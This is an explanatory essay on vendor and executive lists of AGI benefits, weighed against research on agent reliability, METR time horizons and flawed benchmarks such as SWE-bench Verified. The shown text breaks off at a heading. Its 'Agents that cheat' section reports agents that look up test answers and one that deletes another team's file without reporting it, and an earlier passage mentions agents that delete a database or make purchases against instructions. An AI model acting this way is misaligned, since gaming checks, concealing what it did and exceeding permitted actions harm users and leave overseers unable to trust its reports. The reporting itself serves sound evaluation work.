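# Promotional lists of AGI benefits: how well they match what AI can do and when

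## What do lists of AGI benefits promise, and who publishes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, but companies that build or sell AI publish lists of what AGI would do for the public, such as cure diseases, tutor children, drive cars, make scientific discoveries, raise incomes and help with climate change. The lists appear on product pages, in essays by executives and in presentations to investors. Their credibility depends on how reliably current AI works, on the evidence in each sector, and on when, if ever, AGI arrives.

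Some of the listed benefits don't require AGI. Specialised AI does one kind of task, such as driving or forecasting the weather. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, lists safer roads from self-driving cars as a benefit of AGI, but the self-driving cars now on the road are specialised systems. So a listed benefit can arrive before AGI, and AGI might not bring it.

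### What the companies mean by AGI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term AGI in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that another researcher, Gubrud, had used it earlier without Legg's knowledge. Even then, people did not agree on what intelligence was. A survey from about that period collected more than seventy definitions, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

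OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder definition: AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the term imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote worker would and work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body but can direct laboratory equipment, and millions of copies run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

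The definitions from Google, OpenAI and Amodei differ in substance. Suppose a system does nearly all office work as well as an ordinary employee but cannot control a robot. It probably meets Google's definition, since office work is cognitive work. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how much of the economy's value lies in physical labour, and on whether matching human workers counts as "outperforming" them. It falls well short of Amodei's, because it works at the level of an ordinary employee, not a Nobel laureate. An announcement that "AGI is here" could therefore be correct under one company's definition and years early under another's, and the cures that Amodei expects from a system that meets his definition would not follow from one that only meets Google's.

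Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because their agreement limited Microsoft's claim on anything OpenAI made after reaching AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a contract may reward delay and changing definitions of AGI even when nothing technical has changed.

Academics have tried to define AGI in measurable terms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the largest gap in long-term memory storage. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are out of date, but they show that a company could state how close it thinks it is to AGI. None of the lists below uses a scale like this.

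### Vendor explainers

IBM's *Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples*, by Mucci and Stryker, gives the fullest list. It covers customer service, coding, autonomous vehicles and exploration, healthcare, education, manufacturing and supply chains, finance, and research. Each entry describes possible uses in a few sentences, then illustrates them with a short scene. In one, a programmer asks for a function that calculates shipping costs and gets a draft with comments. In another, a factory system notices a slight vibration and predicts that a machine will fail within 24 hours. In a third, astrophysicists learn of an overlooked link between dark matter and star clusters.

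Before listing AGI's applications, Mucci and Stryker name seven skills that current AI struggles with and AGI would have to master, including visual perception, creativity and emotional understanding. They present the applications as coming "once" AGI has mastered all seven. They call AGI theoretical and mention forecasts of its arrival ranging from 2030 to 2050 and beyond.

The page's figures all concern AI that firms have already bought. One organisation saved about $6 per customer call, a 90% cut in cost. In a Deloitte survey of more than 2,800 business leaders, 83% reported a return from AI-generated text. The AGI entries have no figures, but a reader who skims the page may assume they are equally well supported. The page then advises firms to prepare now by building data infrastructure, and ends with IBM's watsonx products and its consulting arm.

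IBM's list is also out of date. Mucci and Stryker's examples of language AI are LaMDA (2021) and GPT-3 (2020), and a coding assistant could now easily write their shipping-cost function. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he had met were already handing over almost all their coding to AI. A vendor's list can understate what AI can do as well as overstate it, and because the entries have no dates, IBM doesn't have to notice when they are out of date.

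Google Cloud's page is shorter and vaguer. It covers healthcare, climate change, productivity, education, transport, round-the-clock assistants and creativity in a handful of sentences, then offers new customers $300 in free credits. Salesforce, which sells software to sales departments, adds diet advice and party planning and calls the applications "quite possibly, limitless". The companies publish these pages to attract business customers who search for "what is AGI". That explains why no entry comes with a failure rate, though it is no reason to think a given entry false.

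### Essays by executives

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a much more serious work. Amodei chooses five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He says he wants to give people something to hope for, because he thinks fear of AI's risks is not enough to motivate them. His central estimate is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and he discusses at some length what would slow this progress, such as the time experiments take.

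He becomes less confident as the essay goes on, which people who repeat its five headings tend to leave out. He argues for the biology estimate in detail, but admits that his ideas on governance are vague and "may be unrealistically utopian". He says the section on how people will earn a living once AI does most work is brief because he lacks clear answers.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) covers the benefits in two sentences near the top: more abundance, a faster economy, new scientific knowledge, and help for everyone with almost any cognitive task. Nearly all the rest is about how to release the technology gradually, who should govern it, and what could go wrong, including the possibility that progress "could hit a wall".

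*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is broader still. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out five principles (democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) and predicts that what people do with AI will dwarf what they did with steam engines or electricity. He gives no dates and says a good outcome is not guaranteed. The essay also has a commercial purpose, as Altman writes that OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, which look odd beside its revenue, follow from its belief in universal prosperity. heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), read the document as a move away from future AGI and towards present questions of power.

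OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), by the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes abundance as a business cycle in which better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for better models. It reports that OpenAI had just cut the price of one model by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Friar also proposes a measure that the other lists lack, the cost of a successful outcome, which includes time, retries, human oversight and errors. She does not report that cost.

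### Statements that name a date

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a video for its investor roadshow, the presentations a company gives before it sells shares to the public. According to the Financial Express article *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, Amodei said in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past, and that he thought this would take less than a decade. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has similarly suggested that AI could end disease within ten years.

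Amodei's sentence gives nearly the same date as his October 2024 essay. He wrote then that his whole list of medical advances might come true in 7 to 12 years, which would mean 2031 to 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But the sentence leaves out the rest of the essay's reasoning. His dates depended on "an aggressive AI timeline", with powerful AI arriving as early as 2026. He put the possible fall in cancer deaths at 95% or more, expected some rare cancers to persist, and warned that damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. In the video he did say "I think", and elsewhere in it he added the condition "if we do this right".

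### Splitting a claim into four parts

Google Cloud's sentence on health is typical of the lists. It credits AGI with the potential to revolutionise diagnosis, treatment planning and drug discovery, "ultimately improving overall health outcomes". A full version of that claim would have four parts:

- **Capability:** what the system can do at least some of the time. Here, it can diagnose illness, plan treatment and find drugs.
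- **Reliability:** how consistently and safely it does so. The sentence has nothing on this.
- **Benefit:** what people gain. Here, better health, with no indication of whose health or by how much.
- **Date:** when the gain arrives. The word "ultimately" stands where a year would go.

Some parts can hold without the others. An AI that spots a rare mutation in one of every three patients who have it has the capability, but a hospital could not rely on it to rule the mutation out. If it spots the mutation every time but no treatment exists, the patient gains little. If all of this works only in 2045, it will not help someone who needs treatment in 2027. The table divides other claims into the same parts.

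| Claim | Capability | Reliability | Benefit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucci and Stryker on factories | Predict machine failures from sensor data | None given | Less downtime, less waste | None |
| Altman on prosperity | Help people find new ways to create value, and discover new science | An aim, with no figure | An excellent life for everyone | None |
| OpenAI on useful work | Resolve support issues, ship software, review contracts | A way to count errors and retries, with no result | More work worth doing, at lower cost | None |
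| Amodei on cancer, 2024 essay | Speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold | None given | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
| Amodei on disease, 2026 video | None in the sentence itself | None given | Four groups of disease become "relics of the past" | Under ten years |

Writers omit reliability most often, and most also omit the date. They nearly always include the capability, but it is frequently the least informative part because it already follows from the definition of AGI. If AGI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, as Google Cloud defines it, then it can tutor a child in mathematics, since people do that. This claim doesn't establish whether such a machine will exist, or whether children would learn more from it than from their current teachers.

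"Could" and "might" hide a similar gap. IBM's opening paragraph on healthcare uses "might" five times in five sentences. No trial result could count against the claim that AGI might lead to therapies with fewer side effects, because the claim stays true even if AGI never does. "Might" also doesn't separate doubt about whether AGI will exist from doubt about whether it would have this effect if it did. The example that follows drops the hedge, and the doctor uploads the records and the AGI "identifies a rare genetic mutation". The AGI succeeds because Mucci and Stryker wrote the scene that way. Hedging is appropriate for something that doesn't exist yet, but a careful writer would say what the outcome depends on and how likely they think it is.

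### Do vague promises escape testing?

Some critics think the vagueness helps the people who make the promises. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and a way for technology executives to avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. Alex Hanna is a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who by their account dismissed worries about AI's carbon emissions on the grounds that AGI, which nobody has built, will solve climate change.

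Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how this lasts. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints. What he calls "deep hype" is about a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so the moment of disappointment never comes. He describes several uncertainties that sustain it, and three apply directly to the lists. Nobody agrees what AGI is, nobody has specified what it would be used for, and nobody knows when it will come. If a powerful new model appears and the cures don't, promoters can therefore say it was not really AGI. If one application fails, they can point to countless others, and if the predicted year passes, they can move the forecast.

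This describes the vendor pages well but is weaker as an argument about the technology, and the critics sometimes conflate the two. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI lacks technical feasibility. Hanna and Bender's description was already a poor guide to what language models could do in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the AI Hype*, found both speculative excess and real breakthroughs, including in protein folding and mathematical reasoning. The complaint about vagueness doesn't depend on pessimism about the technology, because a promise with no definition, error rate or date would be untestable even if AGI arrived next year.

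Amodei's essay is the best reply to it. He defines the system he has in mind partly by properties an outsider can check, such as whether it proves theorems that no one had proved. He sets aside when powerful AI will arrive and predicts what would happen in the 5 to 10 years afterward, and he is open about that condition. He writes that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong". He also anticipates the charge of salesmanship, explaining that Anthropic had kept fairly quiet about benefits partly to avoid looking like propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" (traders' slang for promoting what you own) is bad for the soul.

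A critic can object that even this essay had a commercial setting. The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* that Anthropic was looking for new investors when the essay appeared. That is a reason to check the essay's assumptions, which readers can do because Amodei wrote them down.

The roadshow video is harder to defend on those grounds. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, Amodei argued in August 2026 that marketing campaigns promising to cure cancer would not win the public's trust. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes him from the same month calling the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and one that most people find deceptive. Three months later he made much the same claim to people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's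 shares. His claim is easier to check than IBM's "might", though, because by the end of 2036 anyone will be able to look up how many people still die of cancer.

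## How reliable are current AI agents?

Many of the listed benefits depend on agents, AI systems that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks on their own. An agent that handles refunds, for example, looks up the order, checks it against company policy and sends the money. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) typically score each agent by the share of tasks it completes in a single run, and that score can't separate what an agent can do from how reliably it does it.

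Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of refund request five times. Agent A always gets the same eight kinds right and the other two wrong. Agent B gets every kind right four times out of five. Both score 80%. Agent B is more capable because it can handle all ten kinds. But a shop would rather have A, because staff would soon learn which two kinds to take over, whereas with B they would have to check everything.

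A company selling an AI agent could make it look more reliable than it is by showing only a successful attempt. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of success each time it tries a request, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99.97%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 33%. The company needs just one success for a demonstration video, while a shop with thousands of requests needs nearly all of them to go well.

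Agents have failed in ways that a single score would not reveal. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal assessments had rated all three systems as capable.

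### Four dimensions of reliability

Researchers at Princeton University borrowed their framework from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where regulators want more than an average success rate. The framework has twelve metrics covering four dimensions of reliability.

Consistency means an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions, with similar steps and similar amounts of time and money. Robustness means the agent still works when something around it changes, such as when a tool times out, a database lists its columns in a new order, or a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how serious the breach is. The researchers leave out deliberate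 attacks and the broader question of whether an AI system's goals match people's.

Every metric runs from 0 to 1. To calculate outcome consistency, the researchers run each task five times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. A task that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36, although their accuracy is identical. A task that fails every time also scores 1, because its outcome never varies. An earlier draft of the paper had an error in this formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures from that draft are too low.

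To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, then compare its confidence with the results in two ways. Calibration measures whether its confidence matches its success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it was 80% confident. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers pair each success with each failure and calculate how often the agent was more confident about the success, so random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

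The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. For the agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, the gap is 0.2 on successes and 0.8 on failures, which gives a score of 0.84. If the agent were right 95% of the time and always reported 95%, its score would rise to about 0.95, even though its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score, which they use as the overall predictability score, partly depends on it.

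Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* calculates an agent's safety score by multiplying its chance of a violation by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. One agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97. The tracker leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

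### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The final version of the paper covers fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with the agent changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

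Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Some parts of reliability have improved. Newer models break fewer rules, and their average confidence is closer to their average success. They also handle broken tools well, but rewording the instructions causes more trouble, and the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Consistency and discrimination have hardly improved. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard scored 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt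 a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability partly depends on the scales. An agent that fails five tasks out of six has a reliability score of 0.69, partly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly, which gives it an outcome consistency of 0.80. That leaves little room for improvement. Reliability looks better when measured by the gap to a perfect score, which is 0.31 for the least reliable agent and 0.13 for the most reliable.

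Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant. An agent that succeeds in 99% of all runs can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. At 80%, the highest accuracy in the study, consistency could be as low as 0.36. So the objection may hold for future agents, but not for any the researchers tested.

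The study lists other limits. It used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, ran each agent in only one software framework, and relied on another AI model to judge safety violations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence that accuracy doesn't automatically bring reliability, but weaker evidence of how reliable the December 2026 models are.

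### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

To measure the time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50%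 and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

The curve gives the probability of success as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, so a small b puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon.

The two horizons can be very different. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A customer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five would care about the 27-minute horizon, but people nearly always quote the longer one.

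A five-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, not by how long the agent works alone. The agent usually finishes much faster. The person is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee would also need less time. The estimates are rough. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that readers should take that range seriously.

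An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The current figures, and why none is for 99%

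In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models can complete tasks that take people up to about 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. It estimated that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. METR had to use new, harder tasks because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and it had warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The 27-hour estimate applies to tasks with checkable answers, though METR also found progress on tasks that need judgement.

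The 80% horizon must be much shorter than 27 hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about eleven times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. That estimate is probably too low, because the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons was unusually wide. The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon was no better than those of older models. The comparison is still a reason to expect a horizon of several hours, well short of a full working day, for a user who wants four successes out of five.

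Estimates from work inside AI companies are lower still. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

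William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress looks more impressive than it was. Horizons measured at 80% success, such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If an agent succeeds at about the same rate on every task between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight change can move the point where its success rate crosses 80% by many minutes.

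METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, since one failure in a hundred is hard to detect with only a few hundred. The tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time. Faulty tasks would matter more too, because no agent could reach 99% if a bug made 1% of the tasks impossible. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

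The two readings for Opus 4.5 imply a b of about 0.58, and extending the fitted curve to 99% then gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Opus 4.5 may or may not have been much better than that on short tasks, and there is no way to tell from a curve that METR fitted for readings at 50% and 80%. METR's method therefore gives no usable estimate of what an agent can do in uses that need 99% reliability or more.

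### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the errors are independent and no one corrects them, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That chance is about 90% if the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and about 0.003% if it gets each step right 90% of the time.

Real agents can notice and fix mistakes. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, sees an error message and tries again. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, a check catches nine out of ten errors, and the agent retries once when the check finds one. The error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1.1 in 1,000, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

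That result holds only if the check's errors are independent of the agent's. When the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misread the instructions the same way both times. If half of the errors come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, the check catches only 45% of errors, and the chance of finishing falls to about 57%.

| Success per step | Check | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
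|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 100 | 0.003% |
| 99% | None | 10 | 37% |
| 99% | Catches 45% of errors, one retry | 5.5 | 57% |
| 99% | Catches 90% of errors, one retry | 1.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 1 | 90% |

An agent with a given success rate per step completes more tasks if its errors cluster in a few of them. For example, if an agent misunderstands one 100-step task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no other mistakes, it gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of its tasks.

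An agent can also retry the whole task. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the agent can reliably recognise a correct result, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. The attempts may not be independent, though. At 50% per attempt, five independent tries should succeed 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so its success rate would probably have stayed near two-thirds however often it tried.

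The same arithmetic helps to explain METR's trend. Completing half of all 100-step tasks requires about 99.3% success per step, counting repaired errors as successes, and completing half of all 200-step tasks requires about 99.65%. If longer tasks just have more steps, an agent whose 50% horizon doubles has halved its rate of unrepaired errors. METR's results are therefore evidence that agents are making fewer mistakes in software work. They don't contradict the Princeton study, which treats a drop in failures mainly as a gain in accuracy and examines separately what the remaining failures are like.

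### Agents that cheat

Checking an agent's work and retrying failures can still leave tasks undone, because an agent sometimes passes the check without doing the work. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent satisfies the scoring system through a shortcut, such as tampering with the test, or reaches its goal in a way it shouldn't. Models can learn to do this because developers train them partly by rewarding them for passing checks.

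In the Princeton researchers' own study, some agents looked up GAIA's answers on websites that host copies of them, and the researchers had to block those sites for the final version.

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

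iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds the figures for Anthropic's and xAI's models and for the model that cheated most.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
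| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise in a test of this size, though the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and is probably not a fixed limit of the technology. A claim about what "AI agents" can do reliably may therefore be true of one company's product but not another's.

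Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that gets 50 chances each working day would cheat about twice a week at a rate of 0.8% and about 31 times a day at 62.8%. Both rates apply only when a shortcut is available, so 62.8% is not Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate across everything it does.

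### How much failure a use can tolerate

Mucci and Stryker's list for IBM includes a programmer asking for a draft of a function and a doctor asking for help with a patient. The acceptable failure rates for such uses differ enormously. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish uses by whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

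An agent that drafts documents can save time even if it fails often. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to read, and the reader discards bad drafts and asks for another. If the agent fails half the time, the reader goes through two drafts on average, which takes 20 minutes instead of 60. The agent would have to fail more than 83% of the time before using it took longer than writing by hand. This holds only if the reader can recognize a bad draft. A confident false statement that the reader misses does much more harm than a discarded draft, so discrimination, the agent's ability to signal which of its outputs are likely to be wrong, matters even for an assistant.

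Customer service has less room for error. Mucci and Stryker mention an organisation that saved about $6 per call by using AI. If a mishandled call costs the company $100 on average in wrong refunds and lost customers, the saving disappears once 6% of calls go wrong. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model the Princeton researchers tested.

Even a 1% error rate is far too high for prescriptions that no doctor reviews. A system that issues 1,000 prescriptions a day would get ten of them wrong. If one wrong prescription in a hundred caused serious harm, the system would seriously harm a patient every ten days. With one error per 100,000 prescriptions, it would do so about once in 27 years. Aviation regulators in the United States aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The fair standard for a prescribing system is the error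 rate of the doctors it would replace. A developer can't show that a system meets this standard with a few hundred test tasks, because even 300 correct prescriptions in a row would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%.

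## Do test scores carry over to real work?

A model can do well on a benchmark but badly at the job the benchmark is meant to represent. Its training data may have included the test questions or answers. The grading may fail good work or pass bad work. Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks with easily checked results, which are also the easiest to train a model on. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of AI programming, because it had found leaked answers and faulty grading.

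### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a real bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the change, and has to write the change itself. Hidden tests check whether the new code solves the problem without breaking anything else, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI selected the problems from an older benchmark in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

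By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

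The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem but uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one of them, so models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

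If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%. On that evidence, the benchmark understated what the models could do.

Leaked answers raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

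OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about every problem. All three could recite some of the fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from memory, so the old scores cannot be corrected. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks using the same method. The research group Epoch AI still has a page for the old benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "Flawed".

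Faulty questions limit other benchmarks too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and a two-point lead in that range could be noise.

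### Code that passes the tests but nobody would accept

Automatic tests check what a program does, but they can miss whether the code is readable, documented and easy to change later, which also matters to the people who maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with holistic grading, in which a person judges the whole piece of work, on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Agents did substantially worse under holistic grading, and METR now warns readers of its time-horizon figures about this difference.

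The coding company Cognition built *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) to grade an AI-written change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the shared code. In the comparison Anthropic published in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Stricter grading can't explain the whole gap between that and the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks differ too. But a manager who took the older figure to mean that AI could do four-fifths of the company's programming would have been badly misled.

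### Tasks that are easy to check

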